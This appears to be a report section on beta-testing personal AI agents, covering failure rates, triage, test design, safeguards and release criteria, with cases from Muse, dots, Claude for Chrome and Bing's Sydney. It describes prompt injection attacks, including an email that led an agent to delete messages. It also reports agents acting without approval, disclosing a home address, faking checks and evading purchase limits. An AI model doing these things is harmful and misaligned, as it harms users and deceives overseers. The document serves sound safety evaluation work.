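Complaints rise as more people join a test, even if the agent is improving. In the 1,000-tester plan described earlier, 300 people would be using the agent in week 4 and all 1,000 in week 6. At five tasks a day each, they would give it 10,500 tasks in week 4 and 35,000 in week 6. If complaints rose from 12 to 30 between those weeks, the complaint rate would fall by a quarter, from 11.4 to 8.6 per 10,000 tasks, even though the agent might seem to be getting worse.

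Dividing complaints by tasks can still understate the failure rate, because testers do not notice or report every failure. The team should also check a random sample of tasks. Suppose testers complain about 15 false reports of success in 150,000 tasks, while reviewers find eight in a random sample of 2,000. The sample suggests a total of about 600, so testers would have reported only about one in 40.

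The team should also divide by the number of tasks in which the failure could have occurred. If testers make 3,000 purchases in those 150,000 tasks and the agent makes six of them without approval, the rate is one in 25,000 tasks but one in 500 purchases. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent use their credit card.

Unrequested messages do not belong to any task, so the team needs another measure for them. If 1,000 testers use an agent for 30 days and receive 12 invented messages, the rate is one per 2,500 days of use.

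Reuters' two dozen posts show that Muse had problems, but not how common they were, because nobody outside Meta knows how much those employees used it. Meta's phrase "isolated incidents" is a claim about frequency, which outsiders can't check unless the company publishes a rate.

Teams should calculate separate rates for failures of different severity. Suppose an update cuts the number of duplicate emails an agent sends in a week from 40 to 20, but causes it to make two payments to the wrong person when it had made none before. If the number of tasks stays the same, the overall failure rate will drop by 45%, even though the agent has become more dangerous.

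## Turning findings into tests, safeguards and a release decision

Once a team knows how often its agent fails, it has to decide which failures to fix before anyone else gets access. Suppose a tester complains that a concert sold out while her agent was supposed to be watching for tickets. The agent had stopped checking the site days earlier without telling her.

### Triage

The team first finds out how many other people have the same problem. Suppose its testers set up 300 ticket watches during the beta. The team compares when checks were due with when the agent loaded the page, and finds that 12 watches, or 4%, stopped early. Only two testers complained. In nine cases, the ticket site had signed the agent out, and the software stopped trying after several failed attempts. In the other three, the agent's computer had restarted and lost its schedule.

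Next comes triage, which means sorting failures by urgency:

| Question | The ticket watch |
|---|---|
| How often does it happen? | In 12 of 300 watches. At the same rate, 10 million users would have 120,000 silent stops a month |
| How serious is it? | Usually a disappointment, or a higher price from a reseller |
| Can anyone undo it? | The agent can start watching again in minutes, but the tickets are gone |
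| Who is harmed? | The tester and whoever she planned to take |

On these answers alone, the fault could wait until shortly before release. But the same scheduling software runs other errands, and the team finds that the agent also stopped checking a hospital's website for an earlier scan appointment. The team should grade a fault by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, so this one needs fixing before the next group of testers starts.

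Some failures are urgent even if they happen only once, because they can't be undone. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) mentions a case in which Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and invited them there.

Grading a fault's severity is harder when it has not yet hurt anyone. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, where Muse keeps the user's data and passwords. Meta initially graded it SEV-2, its third-highest severity level, according to Reuters. A team can avoid some arguments about such flaws by recording separate grades for the harm so far and the possible harm.

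### Building a test from the complaint

To check a fix, the team can build an imitation ticket site that signs people out and sells tickets on command. It cannot use the real site because it cannot control when that site does these things.

A full three-week watch involves 3,024 checks, which would take a little over four hours at five seconds each. To save time, most runs can begin shortly before something goes wrong. A few should run all 3,024 checks, in case some faults appear only after thousands.

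The test must define success without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. Here, the agent passes if the imitation site's records and the messages to the user show that it either kept watching or promptly told her it had stopped. The team should first run the test on the old version of the agent. If that version passes, the test has not reproduced the fault.

The engineers should not see every variation of the test. If they know that it always signs the agent out of a concert site on day eight, they may fix that case and leave the agent unable to handle the same problem on a campsite's booking page.

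### What the agent may do to keep watching

This test measures whether the agent is capable of watching a page for three weeks. The safety question is what the agent may do to keep going. It could sign back in with the tester's stored password, solve a CAPTCHA, or open a second account. Each would make the monitoring more reliable, but the tester may not have agreed to any of them, and the site's operator may object. Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly.

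OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back in September 2026 after researchers raised concerns about the model's behaviour. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions.

For the ticket watch, the team could make three changes:

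- Separate software, outside the agent, tracks when each check is due and messages the user if one is an hour late. A broken agent then doesn't have to report its own failure.
- When the user sets up a watch, the agent asks whether it may sign back in to that site, and until what date. It may not solve puzzles or open accounts.
- The user can approve a purchase in advance, but only for two tickets from one seller, up to a total price that includes fees.

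The last change would help someone who is asleep when tickets appear. But an attacker could use a malicious listing to try to trigger the approved purchase, so the team should send this change to red teamers before it reaches beta testers.

### Retesting and reporting

Suppose the team runs each version of the agent 100 times under each condition:

| What happens | What the agent should do | Failures before the fix | Failures after the fix |
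|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets go on sale | Tell the user within 15 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| The site signs the agent out | Sign in again if allowed, or tell the user | 100 | 0 |
| The agent's computer restarts | Resume watching | 35 | 0 |
| The site is briefly offline | Resume without bothering the user | 0 | 18 |

The fix works, but the agent now sends needless warnings when the site is briefly offline. People who get too many of these will ignore the real ones. The team makes the software wait longer before it sends a warning, then repeats all the tests, including those the agent passed before.

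The imitation site covers only the causes the team knows about. The next group of testers can check for others. If they set up 500 watches, the old failure rate would produce about 20 silent stops. If there are none, the rate is probably below 0.6%, by the formula for clean records. That could still mean 18,000 silent stops a month among 10 million users.

The entry in the published safety report could then read:

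> In the beta, 12 of 300 ticket watches stopped early without telling the user. Two users reported this, and we found the rest in our logs. Expired sign-ins and restarts caused the stops. Separate software now warns users when a check is an hour late. In a second test with 500 watches, we found no silent stops, so we estimate that fewer than 1 in 160 watches will stop this way. Users should not rely on the agent for urgent medical appointments.

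An entry like this lets outsiders compare the reported rate with their own experience and see which use the developer still considers unsafe.

### When a new use changes an old assessment

A safety assessment depends on assumptions about how people will use the agent. The team may have judged page-watching to be low-risk because it expected people to use it to look for tickets. If a tester asks the agent to watch a former partner's social media page and report every new photo, the same ability becomes a means of stalking. The team then has to reassess page-watching, even though the software has not changed.

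Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of 28 April 2026 assessed the company's first Muse model for use in its assistant, Meta AI. Meta concluded that the remaining catastrophic risks were acceptable for that use. It also measured how well the model resisted attacks on agents, but called the results "a forward-looking baseline". Most of those attacks assumed that an attacker could exploit accounts the user had connected, an assumption that did not apply to Meta AI at the time.

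The results would have mattered a great deal for a personal agent. Prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11.7% of the time against Muse Spark, 2.0% against GPT-5.4 and 0.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. On AgentHarm, which measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of requests and GPT-5.4 with 10.2%.

Less than five months later, Meta launched an agent that reads people's email and makes purchases. Its model had extra training for this work and the agent had new safeguards, so the April figures do not describe the released product. Meta could not have relied on its April conclusion either, because that conclusion covered only chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, not unwanted actions such as the Airbnb booking.

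Most beta findings concern the product, and the team can deal with them without reassessing the underlying model. Some suggest that the model itself differs from what its developer believed:

| Finding in the beta | What to reassess |
|---|---|
| Watches stop because the software loses its schedule | The product, since any model would fail in the same way |
| A tester has the agent monitor a former partner | The product's rules on whose pages it may watch |
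| The agent claims to have checked a page that it never opened | The model, if the same thing happens in unrelated tasks |
| The agent opens a second account to avoid a limit on ticket purchases | The model, because it may break other rules to finish a task |
| The agent finds and exploits a security flaw in the ticket site | The model, immediately, if its assessment treated this as beyond its abilities |

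Developers sometimes revise their assessments of models. OpenAI had said that its Astra model might reach a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. *Path to Astra* explains that, after gathering more evidence and testing further, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached it. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that Astra needed stronger safeguards. Four weeks later it launched dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra.

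A company that rents its model from a supplier should tell the supplier about findings like the last three in the table, because other products built on the same model may have the same problems, and their developers may not have run a beta.

### The safeguards in Muse and dots

Meta's staff began using Muse in early 2026. Sheasha writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that letting software run unattended with access to their inboxes "didn't always work out as planned". Muse's design assumes that the agent will make mistakes and that somebody may already be attacking it through the emails and web pages it reads.

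Meta splits each user's virtual machine into two parts. Muse works inside a closed-off area, where even full administrative powers do not give it control of the whole machine. The more sensitive services run outside that area, including models that check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for prompt injection and other threats. Muse also cannot overrule the Sentinel that checks what it sends to the internet.

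Sheasha says Meta strengthened Muse using internal testing, red teaming and a private bug bounty, in which a company pays researchers who report security flaws. Sheasha doesn't connect any finding to a specific safeguard, so readers cannot tell whether employees' mistakes led Meta to build the Sentinel or whether its engineers had planned it from the start.

On launch day, Meta opened the bounty to everyone. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. This is a sensible way to recruit people to look for faults that ordinary testers would never notice. It won't do much to catch the ticket watch silently stopping, because that isn't a security flaw.

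OpenAI has concentrated on what dots may do without asking. Dots look for ways to help even when nobody has given them a task, but according to TechSpot, they can use only read-only tools for this research and cannot send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Any action that follows has to pass a separate check, and users must change passwords themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for when a dot may act.

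These limits would prevent some of the trouble that Muse's employees later reported. A read-only dot could still make up a bank balance, but it could not book a flat while looking for ways to help. It is unclear whether OpenAI learned this from testers.

OpenAI retrained the model behind the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, and strengthened the surrounding defences after discovering a new class of prompt injection attacks. It found the attacks through automated red teaming inside the company, so the example supports red teaming more than beta testing.

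### Claude for Chrome, from pilot to release

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how a browser agent's defences changed between a limited test and general release. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a test in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose work was not sensitive or safety-critical.

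Before the pilot, Anthropic tried 123 attacks based on 29 scenarios. New safeguards reduced the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In one attack that succeeded before they were added, an email claimed that the user's employer wanted messages deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic measured both rates in an experimental mode that let Claude act with fewer approvals. By default, Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and it could not use financial websites.

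The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent without complete protection could be wise. His objection is strong because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11.2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 70% of the time. But most of the pilot's users would never have met an attacker, and Anthropic was testing with 1,000 people because it did not think the agent was ready for everyone.

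Anthropic planned to use what it saw in the pilot to improve its models, permission controls and classifiers, which are smaller models that scan for signs of an attack. By November 2025, it was testing the extension with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques, and it reported significant progress since the pilot's launch.

Claude in Chrome, as the product is now called, is available on every paid plan. No attack in an evaluation first developed around the time of the pilot succeeded against Anthropic's newer models, so the company retired it and had professional red teamers supply stronger attacks:

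| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| *Original 123 attacks, August 2025* | |
| Pilot version, without new safeguards | 23.6% |
| Pilot version, with new safeguards | 11.2% |
| *Stronger attacks, 2026* | |
| Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, with current safeguards | 0% |
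| Fable 5, with current safeguards | 0.3% |

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because the attacks changed. But the rows for Opus 4.5 show that the best safeguards available in November 2025 stopped hardly any of the stronger attacks that came later. A result of 0% today could become outdated in the same way, and Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target.

The improvement also lets Claude approve actions it judges safe, after a classifier has compared them with the user's request, although users can switch this off. Users no longer have to approve every click, but they depend more on the classifier being right.

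When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library it uses to train later models and safeguards. The company does not say how many of these attacks came from monitoring real use and how many from red teamers, so the pilot's contribution is unclear.

### When to let more people in

A team should decide what results it needs before the beta begins, when nobody has a launch date to protect. For a developer that wants to go from 1,000 testers to 10,000, the criteria might be:

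| Criterion | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A low enough upper bound on serious failures | No unapproved purchases in at least 3,000, which puts the rate below about 1 in 1,000 | The testers may not resemble later users |
| No open severe failures | Every fault that exposed private data, spent money without approval or harmed a stranger has a fix that passed a retest | A team in a hurry can downgrade a fault |
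| Fewer new use types | The newest group of testers produces fewer than five new types per 1,000 tasks | People may have stopped asking for things that did not work |
| A working rollback | In a rehearsal, the team restores the previous version within an hour without losing anyone's scheduled tasks | A rollback cannot unsend an email |

The third criterion is the easiest to misread because, if the same 1,000 people stay in the test, they will gradually run out of new requests whether or not the agent is ready. New testers give a better measure, since they have not yet learned what to avoid.

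Rollback matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025. If an agent handled 50 million tasks a day and an update introduced a fault in 1 of every 10,000, there would be 5,000 failures during a one-day rollback, compared with about 200 during a one-hour rollback.

The response should also depend on how severe the problem is. The team might widen access despite 20 known formatting errors, but a single case of one user's emails reaching another user should stop the expansion until somebody can explain it.

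Muse's launch would have been hard to justify by these criteria. Just before launch, Meta fixed a flaw that, according to Koebler, could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases. Fixing this severe flaw so late must have left Meta little time to look for related ones. Meta then opened Muse to the whole country at once, so any remaining flaw could affect many people.

OpenAI widened access to dots and the Wallet in stages, which limits the damage from a fault even if the company had other reasons. OpenAI cited efficiency when it opened dots to Plus subscribers. That is a good reason to expect the service to handle the demand, but it is not evidence that the service is safe.

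Anthropic came closest to meeting the first criterion. Before the pilot, it said it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, and it published the later rates when it announced general availability. But it had not set a numerical threshold in advance, so it could decide afterwards what rate was low enough.

### How Microsoft missed its testers' complaints

Findings help only if they reach the people who make the release decision. Microsoft began testing a chatbot codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on the company's support forum that Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

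In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, Matsakis (2023) writes that another user then said Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the user was talking about, and asked whether the post was about Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

More than two months later, Microsoft launched a new Bing with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Within days, users published hostile and bizarre conversations with it. In one, it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

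Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, notes that *Fortune* could not independently confirm the replies Gupta posted. Microsoft also said the Indian test had used earlier models, so the faults may have had different causes. But Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found the same arguing and gaslighting in the forum thread as in the later conversations. Even if the causes were different, the complaint would have given Microsoft a good reason to test long, argumentative conversations before the launch.

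Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a tester outside the lab had already described something very similar. After the launch, Microsoft limited conversation length because long conversations could confuse the model.

Microsoft's testers complained, but on a forum whose staff did not know about the test. A developer can guard against this by giving support staff a short description of the beta and the name of someone on the team. That person should record every complaint, including those on public forums and in other languages, and note what the team decided. Before each expansion, someone outside the team can pick 20 complaints at random and try to trace each one to a decision. If five cannot be traced, the absence of severe failures from the team's list is weak evidence that none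 occurred.

### Does commercial pressure decide anyway?

A sceptic could argue that companies will release their agents when it suits the business, and that a beta only helps them describe the decision as careful. Several of these cases fit that view. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update because users liked it, despite its expert testers' unease. Meta was still fixing a serious flaw just before it launched Muse. Microsoft's early testers had no visible effect on Bing's launch.

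But companies do sometimes delay or withdraw products and features despite business reasons to go ahead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed Muse for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it introduced dots, when a new model would have made a good announcement. Meta withdrew Muse's human callers after its employees objected.

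OpenAI's delay of Astra is better evidence than Meta's delay of Muse. Zuckerberg mentioned the Muse delay while arguing against an industry-wide slowdown in AI development, so it helped him to present Meta as careful. OpenAI gave up more by postponing Astra, and its stated reason was specific. However, researchers raised the concerns about Astra, and Meta's employees raised those about human callers, so neither case shows that a company will delay a launch because of what outside beta testers have found.

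Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe. This is most plausible for failures that customers notice. A company whose agent spends $31 on eggs without asking will lose customers and may have to give refunds. The argument is much weaker for an agent that silently stops watching for tickets, because most users will blame bad luck, and for failures that affect a stranger whose message the agent reads, because she is not a customer. A beta is most likely to change a company's mind about the failures customers notice, which the company would probably have heard about anyway.

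Outsiders could judge the sceptic's claim better if developers published their criteria before a beta and their results afterwards. If a company then missed its launch date because the agent had failed one of the company's own tests, that would be strong evidence against the claim, while lowering the threshold in the final week would be evidence for it.
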